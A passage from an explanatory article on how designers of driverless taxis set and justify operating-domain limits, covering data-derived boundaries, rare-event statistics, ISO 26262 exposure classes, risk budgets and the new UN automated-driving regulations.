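at condition x, where the sum runs over the parameters k, and σᵢₖ is the kernel's width along parameter k. If x differs from the record by one width in a single parameter, the value is 0.61, and at three widths it is 0.01.

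The kernel widths also come from the data. Where records lie close together, the width approaches √(ln N) times the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, where N is the number of records. For 1,000 records the factor is 2.6, which is enough to bridge the gaps between neighbours. Isolated records get narrower kernels, so a single odd record adds little to the domain.

A condition near several records should count as better supported than a condition near only one. The combined membership is therefore

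α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

A condition is inside the computed domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, designers choose a maximum rate of false exclusions, say 5 per cent. They hold back some of the records, compute α for each and sort the values. With 999 held-back records, the threshold is the 50th lowest value. A future record then has at most a 5 per cent chance of falling below it, if it comes from the same process as the held-back ones. A maximum rate of 5 per cent requires at least 19 held-back records, and a rate of one in a million requires 999,999.

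Designers can also supply examples they know to be outside the boundary. The procedure then shrinks the kernels that contribute most at those points until α falls below a chosen limit there. This step guarantees nothing about unsafe conditions for which the designers have no example.

### What the experiments found

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew. The budgets worked as intended. With a budget of 5 per cent, it wrongly excluded 4.9 to 5.2 per cent of new points from inside the domain. At every budget they tried, it correctly excluded at least 93.6 per cent of points from outside.

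They also compared the method with convex hulls on three two-dimensional shapes, using 1,000 records and a fixed threshold of 0.5. Each score below is the area shared by the computed and true domains divided by the area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

| True domain | Kernel method | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate discs | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Banana shape | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Ring | 0.89 | 0.90 |

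The hull fills in the ring's entire hole but still scores well, because the hole takes up only a sixteenth of the disc. The kernel method's errors lie mostly close to the true boundary. Some standard statistical methods, such as kernel density estimation, separated inside from outside slightly better than the new method on these shapes. Christensen and colleagues stress that their method gives the same boundary whatever the order of the records, which makes it easier for a certification authority to reproduce. They do not claim that it is more accurate.

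With more parameters, the result depends heavily on the threshold. In a test with five, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86 per cent of the points it should have excluded. A threshold set from held-back records avoided this. A driving specification can have far more than five parameters, but the artificial tests used at most twelve.

The most realistic test used two components of a collision avoidance system for aircraft, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. Experts had already defined the operating domain of each, and the test used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one. With a budget of 10 per cent, more than 99 per cent of the test points that the method classed as inside the domain were inside it. But the method recognised only 59 per cent of the inside points for the vertical component and 46 per cent for the horizontal one.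 Christensen and colleagues explain that the recorded states leave large parts of the known domains empty.

### Never recorded or never happening

The method excluded 41 and 54 per cent of the inside points in the aircraft test, although its budget was 10 per cent. The budget applies to future records that come from the same process as past ones, but the researchers had spread half of the test points evenly over slightly widened parameter ranges, and many of these fell where there were no records. Rare but required situations also lie in such places, so the method can exclude all of them and use almost none of its budget, just as a detector can miss every wheelchair user and still have a high average score.

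In another aircraft experiment, Christensen and colleagues declared encounters to be outside the domain if the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. They then built the boundary without the records of those encounters. Even when given no examples from outside the domain, the method excluded about 96 per cent of the test points in that region, while a convex hull excluded 45 per cent.

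This counts in the method's favour if the region should be outside the boundary. But the region did contain recorded states, which the researchers had set aside. If the gap had existed because nobody had yet recorded such a near miss, the method would have drawn the same boundary and excluded encounters in which a collision avoidance system is badly needed.

No method that uses only logs can reliably distinguish impossible situations from rare ones. Suppose that wildfire smoke never reaches one city and reaches another once every ten years on average. A one-year log from the second city has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no smoke. If it contains none and the two cities' logs are otherwise alike, any such method must draw the same boundary for both cities.

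Collecting data in the smoke would not be enough if the log has no column for smoke. The smoky afternoon is then logged as a dry one, and the computed domain includes it. A boundary computed from data therefore excludes unrecorded values of the parameters it covers, but allows any value of a parameter that nobody has measured.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the computed domain includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and excludes valid conditions that don't. They intend the method to support experts, not replace them.

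A computed boundary is most useful when designers compare it with a written one and investigate the differences. If a record lies outside the written boundary, either the vehicle left its operating domain or the limit is wrong, as it was for the cargo planes. If the written domain contains a region without records, the designers have to find out why. They can exclude a high sun in December by adding a constraint and giving the astronomical reason. No such reason excludes a wheelchair user crossing at night in light rain, so they need to collect data for that case.

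## How improbable must a possible situation be before it may be left out?

Before designers leave out a possible situation as too unlikely, they have to estimate how often it occurs and compare that rate with a limit. The rate is hard to estimate because designers usually have few recorded cases, or none. The comparison is also difficult, because a rate that looks tiny for one car can mean several events a year for a fleet.

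### Fleet arithmetic

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. That is about 26 million trips a year. An event that occurs once in ten million trips would happen to this fleet about 2.6 times a year. A one-city taxi company that makes 10,000 trips a week would encounter it about once in 19 years.

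The risk to a passenger on any single trip is the same in both fleets. But the number of people hurt grows with the number of trips, so a company that wants to cap injuries has to tighten its limit per trip as it expands. If the one-city company grew to Waymo's size, a situation it had excluded as a once-in-19-years event would occur fifty times as often.

This arithmetic applies to accidents and coincidences. Past frequencies are a poor guide to deliberate attacks on the cameras, because the attacker chooses when and where they happen.

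### What a year without the event proves

Suppose a fleet makes 26 million trips in a year and no car meets a parachutist. If the chance of meeting one is p on each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of meeting none in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

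p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 26 million trips, the bound is about one in 8.7 million, so a year without a parachutist is compatible with about three in the next year if the fleet makes the same number of trips. If the fleet had met one parachutist, the bound would be about 4.7 a year.

By the same rule, a company needs 30 million trips without the event to support "at most once in ten million trips" with 95 per cent confidence. Waymo's fleet makes that many in 60 weeks, but the one-city company would need 58 years. It would do better to use other records, such as reports of parachutists who missed their landing field, to estimate how often one would land near a taxi.

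The bound is valid only if the company would have noticed the event. If its logging software catches half of all cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. A detector trained without examples of parachutists may label one as something else or miss the person, and a developer who later searches the logs for parachutists will then not find that case.

Trips are also less independent than the formula requires. Wildfire smoke affects every trip in the city on the same day, so 520,000 trips in a smoke-free year provide only one year of evidence about smoke. Even ten years of air-quality records without smoke are consistent with a rate of 0.3 episodes a year, or about one every three years.

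### Kinds of situation that nobody has recorded

The rule of three works for an event that somebody has already thought of. For everything else, designers can use the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It gives the combined probability of all the kinds of situation that are missing from a record:

unseen probability ≈ N₁/n

Here n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

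This works because N₁ of the n observations are the only ones of their kind in the record. Each would have been of a new kind to someone who had seen only the others, so the next observation should be of a new kind about N₁ times in n.

Suppose the taxi company's annotators sort 200,000 pedestrians into kinds, such as adult on foot, wheelchair user or person carrying a ladder, and 40 of the kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next pedestrian is of a kind not in the record is then 40/200,000, or one in 5,000. If the taxis pass 50,000 pedestrians a day, about ten of them will be of an unrecorded kind.

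By the rule of three, any one kind of pedestrian missing from this record accounts for at most about one pedestrian in 67,000. Together, the missing kinds account for an estimated one in 5,000. A company that assesses each missing kind separately could judge every one negligible and still encounter several such pedestrians a day.

The estimate depends on how finely the annotators divide the kinds. If they record the colour of every umbrella, many more kinds will appear once and the estimate will rise, although the street hasn't changed. The estimate also doesn't show which kinds are missing or how dangerous they are. It relies on the future resembling the record, so it could not have predicted the arrival of electric scooters.

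A detector seldom learns from a single example, so it handles a kind that appears once in the training data hardly better than one that never appears. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good-Turing idea by setting a minimum number of examples per kind and estimating how much of what a system meets in deployment belongs to kinds below that minimum.

How much the company can do about the missing kinds depends on how many there are. If one pedestrian in 5,000 belongs to a missing kind, and there are 10,000 equally common missing kinds, each makes up one pedestrian in 50 million, and collecting data for one of them removes a ten-thousandth of the problem. Statisticians call a distribution with so many rare kinds heavy-tailed. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the events that trigger failures have a heavy tail, finding enough of them to be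 highly confident of safety may cost more than any developer can afford.

### Conditions that occur together

Designers often have separate figures for two conditions and none for the combination. Suppose heavy rain fills 1 percent of the hours in a year and lanes are flooded for 0.01 percent. If the two were independent, the designers could multiply:

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

Suppose heavy rain falls in 1 percent of hours and lanes are flooded in 0.01 percent. If the two were independent, they would occur together in one hour in a million, or about 32 seconds a year. But heavy rain causes floods. If lanes flood only during heavy rain, the combination occurs in 0.01 percent of hours, or about 53 minutes a year, which is a hundred times the first figure.

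The correct formula replaces the second factor with a conditional probability:

P(rain and flood) = P(rain) × P(flood, given rain)

In this example, lanes are flooded for 1 percent of the rainy time, so the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A combination is never more frequent than its rarest part, so designers who don't know the conditional probability can use the frequency of flooded lanes alone as a cautious figure for heavy rain with flooded lanes.

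The error from treating conditions as independent grows with the number of conditions. A single storm can flood a lane, knock out the traffic signals and drive pedestrians off a waterlogged pavement into the road. Multiplying the separate frequencies of these events would make this scene look practically impossible. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists dependencies between the conditions that trigger failures as an open challenge in this kind of analysis.

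Dependence between conditions can also help designers, because limiting one condition removes much of the other. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi entered a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. The software could recognise standing water and slow down, but on faster roads it might still drive into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), it also restricted operations during intense rain and access to areas where flash floods might occur. The rain limit helps only while rain and flooding coincide. If a lane takes an hour to drain after the rain stops, taxis that return to service immediately can still encounter floodwater.

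### The San Francisco power cut

A shared cause can also affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of several Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

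According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but they occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On that Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came in faster than the company could answer them. Some cars waited, which added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

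Spread evenly over a year, 7,000 crossings would be about 19 a day, but a table of yearly totals would not show this difference in timing. Suppose the one-city company has enough staff to answer 100 requests an hour and normally receives five. If an outage produces 300 an hour, the queue grows by 200 every hour, and most cars that ask for help have to wait even though each has met a situation it was designed for.

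Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. All of this comes from the company's own account, which doesn't include how many requests its cars made or how long they waited.

The one-city company therefore needs two figures for dark signals. One is how often a single car meets them, which determines whether the detector and the driving software must handle them. The other is how often a large part of the fleet meets them on the same day, which determines how much support the cars can rely on.

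### Severity and the exposure classes of ISO 26262

A limit on probability must also account for harm. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) makes this point about ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when a system works as built but does not perform well enough. The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. The risk from the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain depends not only on how many there are, but also on how often each one occurs and how badly it hurts people. The likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario should be "sufficiently small". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard gives no figures for this and suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

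ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018), a standard on faults in vehicle electronics, provides a more definite scheme. Engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, by exposure and by how easily a driver or another person could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from level A to the strictest, level D. QM means ordinary quality management is enough. The table shows the result for hazards that people can hardly control.

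| Exposure class | How often a driver meets the situation | Share of operating time | Severe injury, survival probable | Survival uncertain or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0, incredible | No figure | No figure | No level | No level |
| E1, very low | Less than once a year for the great majority | Not specified | QM | A |
| E2, low | A few times a year for the great majority | Under 1% | A | B |
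| E3, medium | Once a month or more on average | 1 to 10% | B | C |
| E4, high | Almost every drive on average | Over 10% | C | D |

Each exposure class from E1 to E4 represents roughly ten times the exposure of the one before. Moving up one severity class raises the level as much as moving up one exposure class, so the scheme ranks a probably fatal injury about the same as a survivable one that is ten times as frequent.

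The duration and frequency columns can give different exposure classes for the same situation. Snow and ice on the road, for example, fall in E2 by duration and in E3 by frequency. Engineers have to choose the more suitable measure, which is duration if the fault could cause harm at any moment on an icy road, and frequency if the fault is already present when the car reaches the ice.

Engineers can lower a rating by dividing a situation into smaller ones. If crossing pedestrians are in view for 2 per cent of the operating time, the class is E3. If engineers divide that situation by weather, light and clothing into ten equal parts, each part takes up 0.2 per cent and falls into E2, and the level for a fatal hazard drops from C to B. ISO forbids lowering the level inappropriately in this way and advises engineers to combine similar situations. A taxi company could misuse the same method to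 exclude wheelchair users who cross at night in light rain while carrying umbrellas.

ISO also allows engineers to argue for QM, even for deadly hazards, if a combination of unlikely situations is rarer than E1. One of its examples combines a crash that sets off the airbag, a car lying partly in water, and a partially exposed high-voltage system. These events are hardly independent, since a crash can push a car into a river and tear open the high-voltage system's casing. Multiplying their separate frequencies would therefore be the same mistake as in the case of rain and floods.

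ISO excludes fleet size from the exposure rating to stop manufacturers from claiming low exposure just because only a few cars carry the component. This also means that a growing fleet does not raise the rating. If each of 3,791 taxis meets a situation once in a hundred years, the situation stays in E1 or below, although the fleet meets it about 38 times a year.

### An aeroplane on the motorway

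Engineers may use class E0 for situations that arise in the analysis but seem incredible, in which case they record a reason and analyse the situation no further. ISO gives no numerical boundary between E0 and E1. Its examples of E0 are an incident involving an aeroplane landing on a highway, and natural disasters such as earthquakes, hurricanes and forest fires. It describes the first as a "very unusual, or infeasible, co-occurrence of circumstances", which groups improbable situations with impossible ones.

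Planes sometimes land on highways. In February 2026, a single-engine plane made an emergency landing on a busy road in Gainesville, Georgia, and struck three vehicles (PBS NewsHour, *Small plane strikes 3 vehicles in Georgia after making emergency landing*, 2026). Two months later, a driver's dashboard camera recorded a landing on a Pennsylvania highway (ABC News, *Small plane makes emergency landing on Pennsylvania highway*, 2026). In Florida, a plane landing on the I-95 hit a Toyota in rush-hour traffic (Borbon, *Plane makes emergency landing on Florida's I-95 and crashes into car*). In North Carolina, a car ran into a plane that had already stopped on an interstate (ABC News, *Small plane makes emergency landing on highway*). In a case like this, every car that arrives after the landing has to detect the plane as an obstacle.

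These reports refute "infeasible" but not "very unusual". Suppose twenty planes a year land on American roads, each in front of fifty drivers. With roughly 200 million American drivers, one in 200,000 would meet a landing plane each year. If a taxi drives five times as much as a private car, it would meet one about once in 40,000 years, and a fleet of 3,791 taxis would meet one about once a decade.

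Whether E0 is appropriate depends on what else has to go wrong. ISO 26262 covers faults, so a hazardous event needs both the situation and a fault. If a brake fault in that taxi goes undetected for an hour, the chance that a plane lands in front of it during that hour is about one in 350 million, which few people would object to calling incredible.

A detector that cannot recognise an aeroplane fails whenever the situation occurs, even if no other fault occurs at the same time. ISO's method for unnoticed faults fits this case better. Engineers multiply the rate of the situation by the time the fault may persist, possibly the whole life of the vehicle. For a taxi that runs for five years, this gives 5/40,000, or one chance in 8,000. An exposure that is negligible for a brake fault may therefore be too high for a gap in the training data, so the one-city company should not copy the standard's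 E0 examples into its list of exclusions.

The natural disasters need the same caution. ISO bases exposure on the markets where the vehicle will operate, and wildfire smoke or earthquakes may be far from incredible in a particular city. Like the San Francisco power cut, they would also affect the whole fleet at once, when ambulances and fire engines need clear streets. Even if such an event is rare, a court could still find that the designers should have foreseen it, because foreseeability is a separate legal test.

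### A budget for harm

Every method so far begins with a list of situations. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue that such a list cannot support a complete safety argument for a driverless car, because the number of relevant situations is practically infinite and their frequencies vary by season and street.

Exposure also depends on how the car drives. Warg and colleagues give the example of a car whose designers treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, so it drives in a way that seldom requires braking much harder than 4 m/s². If the designers took the frequency of emergency braking from human drivers, they would be analysing a different way of driving, while taking it from their own car would mean assuming the driving behaviour whose safety they have to prove.

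Warg and colleagues start instead from the harm that society will accept. They define classes of consequence, such as light injury, moderate injury and death, and give each a maximum frequency. They then divide all possible incidents into types that don't overlap and leave nothing out, such as a collision with a pedestrian at below 10 km/h. For each class of consequence j, the contributions of all the incident types have to stay below the budget:

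f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j)

Here f(j,k) is how often incidents of type k lead to consequence j, and F(j) is the acceptable frequency of consequence j. Each incident type produces one safety requirement, such as keeping slow collisions with pedestrians below a stated rate.

The table shows a budget in events per 100 million hours of driving. The split of slow collisions into 70 per cent light and 30 per cent moderate injuries is an illustration from Warg and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

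| | Allowed incidents | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian below 10 km/h | 40 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| Collision with a pedestrian at 10 to 70 km/h | 4 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 29 | 14.4 | 0.6 |
| Budget | | 50 | 20 | 1 |

The rest of each budget is for other incidents, such as collisions with cars. If new injury data showed that a quarter of the faster collisions were fatal, deaths would rise to 1.0 and use up the budget. The designers would then have to allow fewer of these collisions.

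With such a budget, the one-city company can calculate how improbable an excluded situation must be. Suppose a parachutist lands close in front of a taxi once in a billion hours, the detector always misses the person, and one such collision in ten is fatal. This adds 0.01 deaths per 100 million hours, or 1 per cent of the budget for deaths. One exclusion of this size seems tolerable, but a hundred would use up the budget and leave nothing for ordinary mistakes. The limit for any one exclusion therefore depends on how many others the company has made and on how severe the injuries would be. An excluded situation that only ever caused light injuries could be much more frequent.

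The approach postpones the analysis of situations until designers have to show that the car meets the limits. Warg and colleagues expect scenario analysis to play an important part at that stage. Direct evidence takes a long time to collect. By the rule of three, showing fewer than one death per 100 million hours requires 300 million hours without a death, which would take Waymo's fleet 35 years if its trips last 20 minutes on average. Minor collisions accumulate sooner, but to infer the death rate from them, designers have to assume that both kinds of incident have the same causes.

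Like an average detection rate, a budget can hide a detector's poor performance for some groups of people. Warg and colleagues note that a low total of deaths would hardly be acceptable if all of them were children. Designers can give a group its own incident type and limit if the perception system can distinguish its members from other people. This works for children and wheelchair users but not for people with haemophilia, who look like everyone else and are more likely to bleed to death after a collision.

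Warg and colleagues leave open how safe is safe enough. They acknowledge that their method may seem controversial because it sets an explicit limit on how many people a system may kill or injure per hour of operation. They argue that existing standards contain such a judgement implicitly, which makes it harder to examine. That is a fair description of the ISO 26262 table, in which a step between two severity classes is equivalent to some change in exposure, although the standard never makes this trade-off explicit.

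### "Practically eliminated"

Nuclear engineers may treat an accident as ruled out if they have "practically eliminated" it. Designers of power plants must practically eliminate sequences of events that could cause an early or large release of radioactivity. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2024 guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, they can do this by ensuring that a sequence is physically impossible or by showing, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely to arise. The concept applies only to accidents with unacceptable consequences that designers cannot reasonably mitigate.

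The IAEA prefers designers to demonstrate that a sequence is impossible. They must show that the laws of nature prevent it, without relying on active components or operator actions. The agency expects this to succeed only in very specific cases. By the same criterion, a sun directly overhead at 52 degrees north is impossible, but a driverless taxi on a motorway is possible, because only its routing software keeps it off.

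For the extremely unlikely sequences, meeting a numerical target is not enough. Designers of new plants typically aim for core damage less than once in 100,000 years of operation per reactor, yet they must still protect the containment building against a molten core. The IAEA asks for engineering analysis, safety margins and protective measures that are independent of one another, with probabilities in a supporting role. Where a plant has a target for radioactive releases, the combined frequency of all eliminated sequences must stay within it, as with the hundred excluded situations in the taxi company's budget. Emergency planning continues regardless of which sequences are eliminated.

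Using one label for both impossible and sufficiently improbable situations helps when a case is hard to assign to either group. For example, no law of nature prevents a thick steel pressure vessel from bursting, but careful manufacture and regular inspection can make this so unlikely that a numerical estimate means little. A shared label lets engineers agree that they have dealt with the vessel without first agreeing on whether it could burst. It also gives them less reason to call an improbable event impossible.

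When engineers treat an improbable event as impossible, they lose information about how long the claim will hold. The claim that a reactor vessel won't fail depends on inspections throughout the vessel's life, whereas a claim based on physics needs none. An improbable event also becomes more frequent as a fleet grows, while an impossible one never happens in a fleet of any size. At one in ten million per year, 400 reactors would have one event in 25,000 years. At one in ten million per trip, Waymo's fleet would have 2.6 a year.

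The word "eliminated" also fits roads less well. Nuclear designers make an accident unlikely by adding equipment, but a taxi company cannot reduce the number of parachutists. If the company wants to use one label for everything it leaves out, it should record the reason beside each entry. For the overhead sun, it needs to record only the city's latitude. For the parachutist, it should record the estimated rate, the data behind it, the date of the next review, and the fleet size at which it will have to repeat the calculation.

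## What do regulators and standards require a driving system to handle?

The taxi company cannot decide by itself which rare situations to leave out. Regulators ask whether a designer should have expected a collision and whether good driving could have prevented it. The answer to both can be yes even if the company's engineers rated the situation too improbable to design for.

### Foreseeable and preventable collisions

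UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In the text that the legal database Lexploria reproduces, an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For preventability, the usual yardstick is a competent and careful human driver. The two questions give four cases:

| Situation for a taxi at 50 km/h | Foreseeable? | Preventable? | Consequence |
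|---|---|---|---|
| An adult steps into the road 40 m ahead | Yes | Yes | The taxi must avoid the collision |
| A child runs out from behind a van 15 m ahead | Yes | No | The taxi should brake to reduce the injury |
| Someone crosses 60 m ahead on a kind of vehicle that did not exist when the company designed the detector | No | Yes | The company should add the vehicle to its data, because it is foreseeable from then on |
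| A crane topples across the street just in front of the taxi | No | No | The company can hardly design for it |

The guidance to Regulation 157 models the careful driver as taking 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The model is meant for motorway traffic, but it also gives a rough idea of what a driver could prevent in a city. The table compares the model driver's stopping distances with those of a system that brakes equally hard but starts after 0.3 seconds, a figure chosen for illustration.

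| Speed | Model driver | System that reacts in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 33 m | 21 m |
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 9 m |

If a child appears 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the model driver hits the child at about 39 km/h, while the faster system stops with 4 m to spare. The collision counts as unpreventable by the human standard, but the next sentence of Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

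Whether a collision is preventable also depends on how fast the car approaches. The model driver only reacts to hazards, whereas a careful person slows down in advance beside a row of parked vans near a school. At 30 km/h, even the model driver would stop well short of the child. A company that treats 50 km/h as fixed can therefore classify a collision as unpreventable even though a slower taxi would have avoided it.

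### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems in general, at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules. It adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR), at the same session. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the two have the same technical requirements. No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, can build the GTR into their own rules.

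No. 185 is not yet in force. It is still listed as a draft in the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. The countries that are party to the agreement have six months from that date to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect sooner, about a month after the vote.

The GTR has no direct effect on manufacturers. Each country decides through its own process whether to incorporate a GTR, and explains in writing if it can't, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations, but that the text may still influence what American regulators regard as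 credible evidence.

The clauses below come from the draft GTR of January 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the last changes to No. 185 before the vote. The changes mostly concern numbering and wording, but they also affect the fallback and data recording requirements.

**Describing the operating domain.** According to Sidley, manufacturers must describe the domain's geographic limits, its roads (type, condition and speed limits), its weather and lighting, and its other road users and traffic. The taxi company's specification already covers most of this, but it would have to add other road users and traffic. The UN is also preparing a guidance document, which adds no new duties. One proposal for it, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that individual values, as well as the attributes they belong to,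 can depend on each other, as dates and sun heights do.

The GTR requires a system inside its domain to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and be free from unreasonable risk. The system must detect and respond to the objects and events that matter for its driving. It "shall not cause" collisions, and it must aim to reduce the severity of any it can't avoid. The GTR sets no numerical threshold for any of these requirements.

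The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objects that nobody can currently measure whether a system matches a careful driver. It also calls the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because sensors get blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. It would prefer a general test of unreasonable risk. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, wants stricter oversight than the industry does but agrees that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria.

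The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose their criteria. They may compare their system with a reference driver, judge its behaviour directly, or combine approaches, and the guidance does not rank these options in advance. Manufacturers must explain their choice and take national differences into account. If they use recorded human driving, they must also select the data appropriately. Data that includes drunk and distracted drivers, for instance, would describe the average driver and set a lower standard than the regulation does.

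A system must also handle the boundary of its operating domain safely and, where necessary, bring the vehicle to a state of minimal risk. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let the authority run its confirmatory tests inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it. The taxi company's limit is 2.5 mm of rain per hour, so a tester could spray the track at 2, 2.5 and 10 mm per hour with a dummy pedestrian on it. Even if the company excludes heavy rain from its service, it may still have to show what its cars do in heavy rain.

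**Finding the scenarios.** The GTR distinguishes nominal, critical and failure situations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, made the same division four years earlier. It is still in force, and the Commission last updated its consolidated text in March 2026. If the taxi company's city is in the EU, its rules apply now.

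Engineers derive nominal scenarios under the EU regulation by analysing the operating domain, then the objects and events the system has to respond to, and identifying the behaviour it needs. They then turn "logical" scenarios, which have ranges of values, into "concrete" ones with a single value for each parameter. For example, a logical scenario might have a pedestrian crossing at 0.5 to 2.5 m/s in 0 to 2.5 mm of rain, and one concrete version has the pedestrian crossing at 1.4 m/s in 1 mm of rain. The ranges therefore determine which pedestrians the tests can include. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) quotes an early draft that requires a system to "manage all normal driving situations reasonably expected in the ODD". That wording sets no numerical limits for the ranges.

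In May 2026, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed that the draft's definition of "other road user" should include animals. Other experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A deer on the road is foreseeable under either definition, but classing it as a road user could change which general duties a car has towards it.

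After deployment, manufacturers must notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, report significant ones within a short time and describe broader trends periodically. They must also use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that one threshold, an injury needing "medical attention", could include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports asks American regulators to also require companies to state whether the car was outside its operating domain and how many miles the fleet had driven.

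Both of these details matter for checking exclusions. Suppose the company excluded a situation because it expected one case in a billion hours, and three reports arrive in the first year. An authority can compare those reports with the estimate only if it knows how many hours the fleet drove. Reports that cover only crashes would also miss every case in which the excluded situation occurred without a crash.

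### Failures without a fault

The UN rules set the goal, and companies use engineering standards to work towards it. ISO 26262, with its exposure classes, covers faults in electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a component fault.

Suppose the sun is 5 degrees above the horizon behind a pedestrian. The camera and software work normally, but glare washes out the person's outline and the detector misses them. ISO 21448 calls the low sun a triggering condition because it turns a weakness in the system into hazardous behaviour. The weakness here is poor detection at low contrast, which the standard calls a performance insufficiency. A weakness can also lie in the specification. If the designers had never required the detector to distinguish scooter riders from pedestrians, a scooter rider would be the triggering condition.

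The standard's division of scenarios into known and unknown, hazardous and harmless, gives the developers a different task in each case:

| | Taxi example | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | An adult crossing in dry daylight | Confirm that the system still copes after each change |
| Known, hazardous | A person in front of a low sun | Improve the system or restrict its domain, then test again |
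| Unknown, hazardous | A person hidden behind a large mirror they are carrying, before anyone has thought of it | Search for such cases and estimate how many remain |
| Unknown, not hazardous | A new colour scheme on the city's buses | Nothing specific |

A company can move a scenario out of the second row by adding more images of people in glare, fitting a second kind of sensor, or keeping the taxis in the depot for the hour after sunrise. The last of these is an exclusion by restriction. Scenarios in the third row are harder to move, because a test can only cover a scenario that somebody has imagined or that turns up by chance.

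A situation can be "unknown" in this scheme and still be foreseeable, because "unknown" describes what the developers know, while foreseeability depends on what competent developers in their position should have known. Wildfire smoke was unknown to the taxi company when it wrote its specification, but anyone who had checked the region's air-quality records could have foreseen it. A collision in smoke could therefore belong in the third row of the table and still fail the legal test.

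### How other people might behave

An operating domain specifies which road users may be present, but not how they behave. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, made this point in another proposal for the UN guidance. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal said that a sentence in the draft was factually wrong because the operating domain does not define traffic behaviour.

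IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must contain for a set of common traffic situations. These include how fast a person or vehicle might move, how hard it might accelerate or brake, how quickly it might change direction and how long its driver might take to respond. The standard leaves the values to manufacturers and regulators, who can adapt them to local traffic.

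The values strongly affect how a car drives. Suppose a person is standing 3 m to the side of the taxi's path. If the company assumes that the person can move at up to 1.4 m/s, they would need 2.1 seconds to step in front of the car. At 4 m/s, the speed of a running child, they would need 0.75 seconds. The taxi has to allow for the higher speed near a playground, but doing so beside every pavement would force it to drive very slowly through the whole city.

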